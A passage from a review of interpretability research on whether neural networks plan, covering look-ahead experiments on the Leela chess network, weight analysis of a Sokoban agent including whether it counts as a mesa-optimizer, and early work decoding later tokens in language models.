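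If a researcher could use the probe to replace "rook to h4" with another future move, and Leela then chose the first move that prepares it, this steering experiment would clearly show that the representation of the future move controls the choice. The team had no such result. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but so do other changes of similar size.

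### When the first two moves land on different squares

The figures above are for the whole set of puzzles, and in most of these the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues also separately analysed the remaining 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles in which the first and second moves have different targets. The effects were generally much weaker in these puzzles, but patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe still gave qualitatively similar results.

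L12H12 was the exception. In these puzzles, removing the single entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st had less effect than removing the other 4,095 entries together, the reverse of the result for the whole set. The team checked whether the head was instead sending the information to the 2nd move's target, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect. They concluded that L12H12 may do something different in such positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later also found that the head matters most when the first two moves share a target.

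The finding about L12H12 therefore mainly concerns exchanges and sacrifices like the one on g6. The overall averages also depend on the mix of puzzles. In the original Lichess collection, just over half the puzzles have different targets for the first two moves, so a sample with that mix would probably have shown smaller effects. Jenner and colleagues suggested that sacrifices may call for more look-ahead, or that some of the components they identified specialise in them.

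### How the team arrived at the hypothesis and the filters

Jenner later said the work was less orderly than the paper, which presents its filters, then the hypothesis, then the experiments. He expected from the start to find search, because he felt fairly sure that any network as strong as Leela must be doing something like it. The team first planned to train probes to read future board positions from the activations, which immediately raised questions of definition. A linear probe works only if the network encodes the future board in a form close to the one the researcher chose for the labels. When several futures are plausible, the network might represent only the most likely one, all of them, or a separate one for each move it could make now.

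Activation patching was among the team's early experiments and required fewer of these decisions, because it measures which squares matter without specifying what they represent. Jenner had expected the altered square and the target of the 1st move to matter, but the importance of the 3rd move's target surprised him. The architecture gives good reason for the hypothesis about squares, but the team did not write it down as a prediction before seeing any data. The paper describes patching as the way the team found the squares that might be involved in look-ahead. The probe came later still, since its design copies L12H12.

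The team added the weak-network filter after ordinary tactical puzzles gave promising but noisy results, with effects that were often small. Jenner suspected that pattern matching was enough to solve many of these puzzles. When the team discarded every puzzle the weak network could solve, the results immediately became cleaner. For the altered boards, the team first tried patching in activations from randomly chosen positions, which made many parts of the network seem important. Small manual changes that affected the best move in a non-obvious way worked much better, and the team then used the weak network to find such changes automatically.

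This seems to conflict with the paper, in which Jenner and colleagues write that they chose the filtering procedure and its thresholds by checking whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and that they "did not tune" it on any interpretability results. Both accounts can be true if they concern different decisions. The noisy early results led the team to look for harder puzzles and to use a weak network to find them, while the detailed settings, such as the limits of 10% and 50%, came from looking at chess positions. On this account, nobody tried several thresholds and kept the one that produced the largest effect.

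The team decided to use this kind of filter after seeing weaker results without it, so the clear effects on the filtered puzzles show where the effect is easiest to see and are not a fresh test of the hypothesis. However, the team did not adjust the cut-offs to get the high value of 1.88. The filter also has a justification that does not depend on the results, since a position that simple heuristics can solve is a poor place to test for look-ahead.

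The definition of look-ahead changed during the work. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but "had to settle for something much broader". He said they chose their definition mainly because it described what they could show the network was doing.

### Why they claimed look-ahead and not search

Every experiment followed only the principal variation, which is not enough to show that Leela searches. Jenner suggested that Leela could look ahead without searching, for example by examining one promising line and falling back on a safe move chosen by heuristic if that line turned out badly.

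The experiments also do not show whether Leela works backward or forward, as Jenner told Filan. It might start from the attractive move rook to h4 and work back to the knight move that prepares it, or it might start from several possible first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation, which would be much closer to search.

He strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, and the team had informal evidence for it. They set up a few positions where either of two first moves would begin a mating attack. When they intervened on one of the moves, Leela's estimate of its chances stayed high. When they intervened on both, the estimate fell by more than the separate effects would suggest, as would be expected if the network represented either attack as enough to win. They did not publish the experiment because they had no easy way to find many such positions automatically. Their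 filters had been designed to select positions with only one line to look for.

Jenner and colleagues made their claim slightly more cautious between versions, although the main measurements stayed the same. In June 2024 they called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead in neural networks", and in the conference version "clear evidence". In both versions they limited the claim to certain positions. Jenner told Filan he guessed that the network is always doing some look-ahead, but that in many positions heuristics already settle the move and the look-ahead doesn't change the output.

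*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. Leela may not meet this definition even if it does search. Some researchers worry about optimizers because the same search procedure could work just as well for a different objective. Jenner thought it unlikely that Leela contains anything like this, because any search it had learned would probably be specific to chess, rely on many chess heuristics, and could work without the network representing the goal of winning. The team did not look for an explicit objective, so this was a judgement about what training was likely to produce.

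## 2024–2025: whether the chess tests can tell look-ahead from pattern recognition

When Jenner and colleagues announced their results on the discussion forum LessWrong, a user called p.b. replied that Leela might have learned to recognise positions in which a familiar sequence of moves works, rather than to look ahead. The user called this multi-move pattern recognition and argued that the team's methods could not distinguish it from look-ahead, even in principle.

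### The knight sacrifice as a memorised pattern

p.b. used the puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then gives mate with the rook on h4. During training, a network could learn that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. At first this pattern would be crude, and the network would sometimes choose the sacrifice when it fails. If Black has a bishop on d2, for example, the bishop can answer the rook's check by dropping back along its diagonal to h6, where it blocks the check. If Black has a knight on g2, the knight can simply take the rook on h4. With more training, the network would learn these exceptions one by one.

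To apply the finished pattern, the network must compute whether a rook can safely reach h4 and whether Black can block on h6. Information about h4 must therefore influence the score for knight to g6. Patching h4 would lower the odds of the sacrifice, as would cutting the connection from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues had reported these same effects as evidence of look-ahead.

For p.b., the difference lies in how the network obtains the information. A network that looks ahead uses a general procedure to predict the next moves, work out the position they lead to and assess that position. A pattern-recognising network has learned from many examples of one tactic, and p.b. expected that it would be unable to find that tactic if the training data had contained no examples of it.

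The two sides partly used different definitions. p.b. used "look-ahead" only for a general algorithm that also works on unfamiliar combinations. The team had made a weaker claim, but the objection still matters for it, because the information at h4 might describe only the current board and not a future move.

### Jenner's continuum and p.b.'s unseen combination

Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn only that a bishop on h6 prevents a rook's mate from h4. It might learn the same for rook mates anywhere on the h-file, for rook mates on any file, for mates by a bishop, or even for a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. The most general case would be a program that relies on simple algorithms such as tree search, without complex heuristics, and for which a position is hard only if it has many branches or requires many moves. Jenner didn't expect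 any real network to be like that, and pointed out that humans aren't either.

He guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle. His main evidence was that the same attention heads seem to help the network consider future moves in a broad range of positions. There is no obvious reason why a network that had memorised each tactic separately would share heads between them. He thought the probe also supported his guess, though more debatably.

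p.b. agreed that Leela must have general parts, including some that compute whether a given piece can reach a given square, but denied that they amount to look-ahead. Suppose no training game had ever included a piece blocking the rook's mate from h4. The network might correctly compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6, but it would have learned no connection between that fact and the sacrifice, so it would still choose knight to g6. A network that looks ahead would follow the line to rook h4, find the reply bishop h6 and reject the sacrifice, even though the combination was new to it.

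This is a good answer to the argument from shared heads. L12H12, which often carries information from the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st, could be a general component used for thousands of separate patterns. Its reuse rules out only the crudest kind of memorisation, in which every position has its own entry.

p.b. also proposed a thought experiment. Train a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. Remove one tactic from the mate-prediction examples but leave it in the move-choice examples. The network would still play the right moves, but it would never have learned that this tactic leads to mate. If it relies on patterns, p.b. argued, it should fail to predict the mate. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the final position and find the mate there.

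Jenner thought the mate prediction would probably be right for a narrow tactic. He was less sure about a broad family of tactics, but thought success was plausible if the two outputs shared most of the network. A correct prediction might then come from the shared layers, without the network following the moves to the end, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

p.b. remained unconvinced and regarded everything Jenner had described as pattern recognition. People recognise many tactics at a glance, and calculation feels different because it takes effort. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, checking the conditions of the pattern without calculating. The puzzle that best illustrates the team's hypothesis is therefore one that an experienced human can solve without looking ahead.

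### A test on composed chess problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that used Leela's estimate of its chances of winning. When Leela chooses the first move of a mating sequence, that estimate should be high if it has found the mate, but might stay moderate or low if it chose the move because the position resembles others where such moves worked.

The test positions were chess compositions, which are invented puzzles whose solutions are usually meant to be hard to guess. They differ from positions in ordinary games, so a network that generalises poorly should struggle with them. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of the German composition society Schwalbe, removed those with non-standard rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White has such a large advantage that several moves win and the challenge is to find the fastest.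 Leela was never trained to find the fastest win, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although deeper mates are usually harder for human solvers and search programs. Its win estimate averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% on the problems it got wrong. When White was far behind in material, the average win estimate fell to zero even on problems where Leela chose the winning move.

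p.b. accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but considered it ruled out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of its success. The result on depth supports this less well than it first appears to. p.b. suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to include something beautiful. If so, the short problems were harder to guess for reasons unrelated to depth. The win estimates are better evidence, since a player who had found a forced mate would not rate the position as lost.

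Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela might get many first moves right by luck, because they look natural even to a player who does not know why they win. A low win estimate would then be unsurprising, and would be weak evidence about positions where Leela does look ahead. His team had used the weak-network filter to avoid such cases, so that a correct first move would be evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic.

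p.b. had considered the same filter but expected critics to object that the puzzles had been selected because such networks are bad at them, which would make it unremarkable that a larger network was bad at them too. Both choices make sense for the claim each person wanted to support. Jenner needed Leela's successes to be meaningful, and a filter that removes easy puzzles helps with that. p.b. needed its failures to be meaningful, and the same filter would have weakened them.

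By the end, Jenner and p.b. disagreed more about concepts than about Leela. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. He had noticed informally that the mechanisms his team found are much less common in random positions. p.b. suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems where both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a look-ahead algorithm should transfer to them while ordinary tactical patterns would be useless. Jenner agreed that Leela would learn them faster than an untrained network, but expected the advantage to come mostly from something closer to pattern recognition. He could not think of an experiment for which he and p.b. would clearly predict different results.

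### Five and seven moves ahead

Jenner and colleagues tested only the 3rd move of a single line. Two later studies relaxed these restrictions. Cruz extended the tests to the 5th and 7th moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns, and then to positions with two good lines.

Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each new square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. The knight sacrifice is therefore a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123. The five-move puzzles came from the original dataset. Cruz assembled about 2,200 new seven-move puzzles with looser filters, which allowed the weak network to give the first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer required it to rate the opponent's reply as forced.

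Future moves had less influence the further ahead they were. Patching the target of the 5th move had a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles, though its size varied greatly. Patching the target of the 7th move had a small effect. A probe for the 7th move's target did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and Cruz concluded that seven moves is probably near the limit of what the network can look ahead. For comparison, the largest effect of patching a single attention head in three-move puzzles was a fall of 0.73 in log odds (L12H12, in 112 puzzles), which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%.

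The effects also depended on the two moves before the one being tested. They were largest when those two moves landed on the same square, as in an exchange, and smaller when all three moves landed on different squares. They were smallest when the player's move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This order held for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th move, the effects were about equal in the first two cases and again smallest in the third. Similarly, in some five-move puzzles L12H12 carried information from the target of the 5th move directly to the target of the 1st.

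This adds to Jenner's argument about reuse. If a network stored each tactic as a separate pattern, there would be no particular reason to expect it to treat moves 3, 4 and 5 in the same way as moves 1, 2 and 3. But Cruz formulated the rule after inspecting these results, and there were exceptions. In puzzles of the type 12334, for instance, L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move's target when the rule predicted the 5th. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it does not. This fits p.b.'s view about as well as Jenner's. Cruz acknowledged that the study could not determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

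### Positions with two good lines

Jenner's team had found no easy way to collect positions with two winning attacks. Cruz searched more than 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and gave both the reply and the follow-up at least 70%. The player's four target squares all had to be different, and neither line could be a quick mate. Only 609 puzzles qualified, about one in 6,700.

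If Leela looks ahead along both lines, A and B, then disrupting the third move of B should make the first move of A more likely. In many cases it did, and the reverse also held. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the four groups for which Cruz shows results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Leela's move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score also raises A's probability. The result is good evidence that information about a later move matters in both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because converting scores into probabilities would produce the same shift by itself. L12H12 seemed to handle the two lines independently, carrying information from each line's 3rd move to that line's 1st move. One could call this a very small search, in which the network evaluates two candidates side by side and the output layer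 picks the better one, but a network that had recognised two patterns at once would show the same effects.

Cruz also constructed a few positions in which either of two first moves leads to mate on the next turn. Leela did not always choose one of these moves, even in fairly simple positions. Cruz found no such position among the Lichess puzzles and suggested that Leela might never have encountered one in training. If so, its mistakes resemble the failures that p.b. predicted on unseen combinations. However, Lichess puzzles are supposed to have only one winning move, so the lack of such positions there is weak evidence about Leela's training games.

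### Puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves. In a study first released in August 2025 and later revised, Sandmann and colleagues examined some that it fails to solve. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer of Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gave a complete set of move probabilities for every layer.

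The researchers checked whether these intermediate outputs were meaningful by having them play chess against one another. The outputs' ratings rose from about 350 before the first layer to about 1,080 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,270 for the full network.

In many puzzles the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. In one position, Black wins by giving up a rook on g4. That move had a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but only 12% in the output, where moving the rook to f1 had a higher probability. Yet when the researchers gave Leela the position after each move, it estimated a 98% chance of winning after the sacrifice and less than 1% after rook to f1.

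Sandmann and colleagues called such positions forgotten puzzles. They kept the original filters for difficulty and forced replies, and still required Leela to find the later moves once the first had been played. They dropped only the requirement that it choose the correct first move. This yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

A middle layer can also choose the winning move without looking ahead. Early layers tend to favour greedy captures, and most of the winning moves in forgotten puzzles are captures or checks, so a weak player who favours such moves would find some sacrifices by accident. To test whether more than this preference was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments by Jenner and colleagues.

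All three signatures appeared. Patching the target of the 3rd move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, removing the single L12H12 entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. The probe for the 3rd move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

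The researchers also estimated how often look-ahead was present, counting it as present if patching the 3rd move's target had a larger effect than 95% of patches to a random square. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching. In 2,068 of these, the correct move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Removing the L12H12 entry displaced it in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 entries. When they also removed the matching entry in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the same information may reach the first move's target by other routes. They show how often the choice of move depends on this connection more directly than the original experiments did, because they count changes in the top move and not only in its odds.

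### Why the right move disappears

Leela mostly chose quiet moves instead of the winning sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as king safety and threats. They calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change these scores, and found that later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

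They then steered the network away from this preference by shifting the activations at layer 13 in the direction that makes Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering does more than uncover answers the network had already found. It seems to make Leela play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety contributes to these failures, but the 71.7% does not measure how often Leela had worked out the solution and then discarded it.

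Sandmann and colleagues also recorded Leela's win estimates, which averaged 63.0% on solved puzzles and 21.6% on forgotten ones. This gap is much wider than the one p.b. had found between solved and unsolved compositions, which fits Jenner's suspicion that Leela often solved the compositions without computing why its move worked. But Leela had to give the correct first move in each solved puzzle a probability of at least 50%, a condition p.b. did not impose, and this alone would raise the average.

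Leela's win estimate largely reflects the moves Leela itself is likely to play. The researchers took its win estimate after every legal move and weighted each by the probability Leela gave that move. For forgotten puzzles the result was 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. If Leela prefers a winning move but gives it a probability of only 40%, we would therefore expect a win estimate near 40% even if Leela has found the mate. This makes p.b.'s measure less decisive than it seemed.

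### What the solved-only filter left out

Jenner and colleagues had excluded puzzles that Leela failed because they would not know which future moves to look for. Looking for the correct line worked well in forgotten puzzles, but this does not extend to failures in general, because Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which some layer had already ranked the right move first. Their results on the general set imply that no layer solved about three in five of the puzzles Leela failed there. It remains unclear which line, if any, the network represents in those puzzles.

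The filter also hid how weakly the signs of look-ahead correlate with Leela's play. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so every sign of look-ahead in the set comes with a correct move. Tests on these puzzles can show that the represented line contributes to the choice of move, but not how often the network represents a winning line and plays something else.

Sandmann and colleagues concluded that Leela computes the solution by look-ahead and that its preference for safety then overrides that solution. Their evidence for look-ahead comes from the tests p.b. had criticised, so p.b.'s objection also applies to forgotten puzzles. A network could recognise the pattern for a sacrifice in its middle layers, using information about the square where the next piece will land, and then reject the sacrifice as too risky. p.b. had written that proving Leela does not calculate would require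 control over its training data or much more powerful methods for interpreting networks. Cruz likewise suggested testing positions absent from the training data, or versions of chess with slightly different rules.

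## 2025–2026: what the Sokoban network's weights showed that probes had missed

Bush and colleagues, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues in their 2024 study, had used probes to read from the Sokoban agent's internal state the directions in which it will later push the boxes. Both groups could redirect some pushes by changing that information. The probes did not show how the network works out the directions or how it chooses between routes. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of a DRC(3,3) agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), first released in June 2025 and revised in May 2026.

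A patching experiment covers only the positions researchers tested. The weights are the same for every position, so an explanation based on them can cover levels that nobody has tried.

### Channels that hold future moves

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Taking the same number at every square gives a board-shaped map called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. In some of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, a high value at a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it in one particular direction. A box's route is therefore spread over several channels, with its pushes to the right in one and its downward pushes in another.

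Twenty channels each represent box pushes in a single direction. Others represent the player's steps or mix several directions, and 21 have no clear meaning. To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real values, but only 21% without the later moves. For the player's channels, the figures were 51% and 13%.

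Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. If the agent will push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later, the "down" push is stored in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the "right" push. The earlier probes could not have shown this, because their labels allowed only one future direction per square.

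### How a path grows and retreats

The network builds paths from both ends. Some of its convolutional filters, or kernels, detect a box and activate squares ahead of it. Others detect a target and activate squares from which a box could arrive.

Other kernels extend these fragments. In a "right" channel, a path that starts at a box grows to the right, and a path that starts at a target grows backward, to the left. Turning kernels pass the activation to the channel for another direction, so a path can turn a corner. They have smaller weights than the straight-line kernels, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a learned model of Sokoban because the kernels encode where a box ends up after a push.

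Each convolution can extend a path by only one square, so the fragments from a distant box and target need many updates to meet. The paths keep growing while the agent stands still, which could explain the benefit of thinking time that Guez and colleagues measured in 2019. These paths represent future pushes, so the network does more than map reachable squares, which would also involve spreading information outward from square to square.

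Paths also have to stop. Walls, targets and the squares next to boxes add negative values to the path channels, which keep a path from running on. The extension kernels can then carry a negative value back along the path and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking and demonstrate it on a 20 by 20 level:

1. A path growing back from the target reaches a junction and goes straight on.
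2. It meets a wall, turns and runs into a second wall, where its value becomes negative.
3. The negative value spreads back towards the junction and weakens the route chosen there.
4. The other branch can now grow, and it meets the path coming from the box.

When the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive, the path continued straight through the wall. They tested the same change on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels but only 49% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions.

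### Two equally good routes

Suppose a target lies below and to the right of a box, with open floor between them. The agent can push the box down then right, or right then down, and both routes are the same length. The "down" and "right" channels are both active at the box's square, but the agent can make only one of these pushes first.

The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square. Leaving out turns and the network's gates, the update for direction $d$ at square $s$ is roughly

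$$x_d(s) \leftarrow a\,x_d(s) + b\,\big[x_d(s-e_d) + x_d(s+e_d)\big] - w\sum_{d' \neq d} x_{d'}(s) - o(s)$$

where $x_d(s)$ is the activation, $e_d$ is one step in direction $d$, and $o(s)$ is the negative contribution from an obstacle. The term with $b$ extends paths, and it also carries negative values back along them. The term with $w$ makes the directions compete.

In an invented example that includes only the competition, with $a = 1.5$ and $w = 0.5$, "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48. The values are 0.54 and 0.46 after one update, 0.58 and 0.42 after two, and 0.66 and 0.34 after three. The gap doubles each time, and after two more updates "right" has fallen below zero, so the small initial advantage has decided the route. If $w$ is zero, both values grow instead.

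Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes started with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within the first two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network can hold two routes at once and that particular weights determine which one survives. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can store a later push.

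The researchers also tested whether the network chooses routes for being short. On a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, they wrote unfinished versions of both into the agent's starting state. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first. In normal play, the shorter route usually connects first because all routes grow at about the same speed.

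Once the network has a route for a box, the player's channels copy it, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. They also add a path for the player to reach the box. Another set of channels picks out the next step. After each move, the new picture of the board erases the part of the path the agent has just completed.

### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the agent depends on its path channels by disrupting the contents of different groups of channels and measuring how the solve rate changed on medium-difficulty levels.

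| Channels disrupted | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% |

The drops appear to be relative to the intact network's solve rate. The paper reports a 100% drop for a different ablation that left no level solved, which would be impossible in percentage points because the intact network already failed some levels. The last column of the table is calculated on that assumption, starting from the intact network's 76.6%.

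The fair comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, since disrupting 59 would probably do more damage whatever they held. Disrupting 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as disrupting the 37 others. Those other channels still matter somewhat, as one would expect if some of them mark targets and boxes.

In another test, the researchers edited individual channels to make a box or the player go in a different direction. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the player's channels. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported 82.5% and 20.7% for their earlier probes, but those best-case figures count a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The averages were 49.3% and 7.1%. Even against the best-case figures, editing the player's channels worked far better than using the probe. For the boxes, the improvement was small, so the probe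 had already captured most of what is needed to redirect them.

The straight-line pattern is clear when many kernels are averaged, but most of the individual kernels connecting one "down" channel to another do not show it, so the algorithm as described is a summary of many irregular parts. To support that summary, the researchers trained four more agents from different random starting points and found similar channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most of these agents also had the pattern of weights that makes directions compete. In the main network, this competition pattern emerged after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

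A test on larger boards is more convincing, because the researchers used the explanation to repair a failure. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. When the researchers ran its recurrent layers on larger ones, with a simple probe to read out the next move, it solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but no further, because activations in the path channels faded as a path grew longer. The researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, and the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The same change let it solve the backtracking level at 40 by 40, although the original network had failed at 30 by 30. With a factor of 1.4, the agent's path on the larger version became stuck in a loop.

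This bears on the strongest of the four claims about planning, that a network compares plans with a general algorithm. The extension kernels apply the same rule at every square and work on layouts much larger than those in training, but only up to a limit that the training boards seem to have set. Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour their account does not explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and they do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

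### A choice without a separate value for each plan

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about the project given before its Sokoban results, Garriga-Alonso (2023) expected the network to contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe could read. The team's 2024 study therefore used a probe to look for each plan's value. The probe found no such values, and the team concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search.

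The weights suggest a reason for that failure. The strength of a path's activation both marks the route and determines whether it wins. Obstacles weaken a path, and connecting to a stronger fragment strengthens it. These changes spread from square to square, and routes compete wherever they require different pushes from the same square. So the network doesn't need to compute a number for each whole plan and compare them.

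Calling activation strength a value could make the idea of evaluation too broad. An image classifier also chooses the label with the highest activation, and few people would call that a search over plans. The case for evaluation is stronger in the Sokoban network because a route's activation rises or falls depending on where the route leads, as the experiment with the second wall shows.

The 2024 study had defined search broadly enough to include this, because its definition allowed partial plans and heuristic evaluation. Its test was narrower, since it assumed that each plan would have its own readable value. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues instead compared the network with the usual parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action does, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing a plan. This let them look for each part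 separately and accept it in an unfamiliar form.

The weight analysis still built on the earlier probing work. The researchers identified path channels by comparing activations with the future moves of boxes and the player, the same quantities that Bush and colleagues had used as labels for their probes. Bush and colleagues had also seen the decoded plans grow from boxes and targets at the same time, and had described the process as similar to bidirectional search. The 2024 study had already identified the four channels that encode the agent's next action. The researchers therefore knew from the probes what to look for, and used the weights to explain how the network produces it. The probe labels did not include the competition between directions or the retreat of blocked paths, so these findings depend less on what the probing studies had counted as a plan. If some of the 21 unlabelled channels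 hold a plan in another form, this method could easily have missed it.

### The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as a mesa-optimizer. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which calls the training process the base optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on an objective the programmers set. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to choose among its outputs is the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ. For example, if every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to seek red things. It would do well in training, but in a building with blue doors it would go to other red objects.

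An optimizer in this sense needs both a search and an explicitly represented objective, and the researchers had applied the term to the agent before they had evidence of either. In a 2024 forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, they called it a mesa-optimizer, mainly because it benefits from extra thinking time. One reader pointed out that the definition requires search, and asked how they knew that the agent used the time to search rather than just to extract more complex features from the current board. The path channels largely resolve this doubt, because they show that the network extends alternative routes, abandons blocked ones and selects one of those that remain.

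The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to meet. Taufeeque and colleagues point to the activation strengths as a learned value function. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously describe what they found as "sort of a value function". The slides also define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, without requiring it to represent the goal explicitly. In the Sokoban network, the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the kernels that start, extend and stop the paths. Nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that could be replaced without changing the search.

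An earlier result from the same research programme shows how little a network may need to do to fit the looser meaning. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that starts at the dead ends of a maze and rules out corridors until only the route is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to teach much about more capable mesa-optimizers. Only one route connects any two points in those mazes, so the network never has to choose the better of two solutions. The Sokoban agent chooses between routes, which makes it a better example, but its goals are almost as narrow.

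Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the agent's value function differs from its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, so a 13-square route should lose about 0.6 points more than a 7-square route. The path channels do not record this penalty, and the agent chose the longer route when both were equally close to completion. The researchers describe the difference as benign.

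That experiment is weak evidence of a different goal. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes at the same pace and returns the first to arrive, finds the shortest route without calculating any lengths. If someone started it with a long route almost finished, it could return that route, but its purpose would still be to find short ones. The Sokoban agent may likewise have a search method that usually serves the training reward but fails when researchers write half-finished routes into its memory. Evidence of a different goal would look more like the red doors case, in which the agent competently pursues something that training did not reward, in an ordinary level and without interference.

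## 2025: rhyme planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Language models lack the board-shaped layout that suggests where to look for a plan in the chess and Sokoban networks. In early studies of look-ahead in language models, researchers therefore asked more broadly whether the activations at one word contain information about later words, and why training would put that information there.

### Decoding later words from a single position

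In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. They took the activations at one position after one layer and tried to recover the tokens the model would output later. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and they tested whether they could also recover "York" from the activations at "in".

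The most successful method inserted these activations at the end of a short artificial prompt optimised to bring out information about later tokens. At the best layers, the model then predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on token-pair frequencies. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the next token it peaked at the last layer.

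Pal and colleagues counted accuracy above a baseline as evidence, which is a much weaker standard than look-ahead requires. "York" is a likely continuation of "New", and the model already had "New" in its input when it predicted "York". They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Familiar names do not explain the whole result, since accuracy on multi-token names was no higher than on other text. But the experiments did not test whether information about "York" influenced the choice of "New".

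### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

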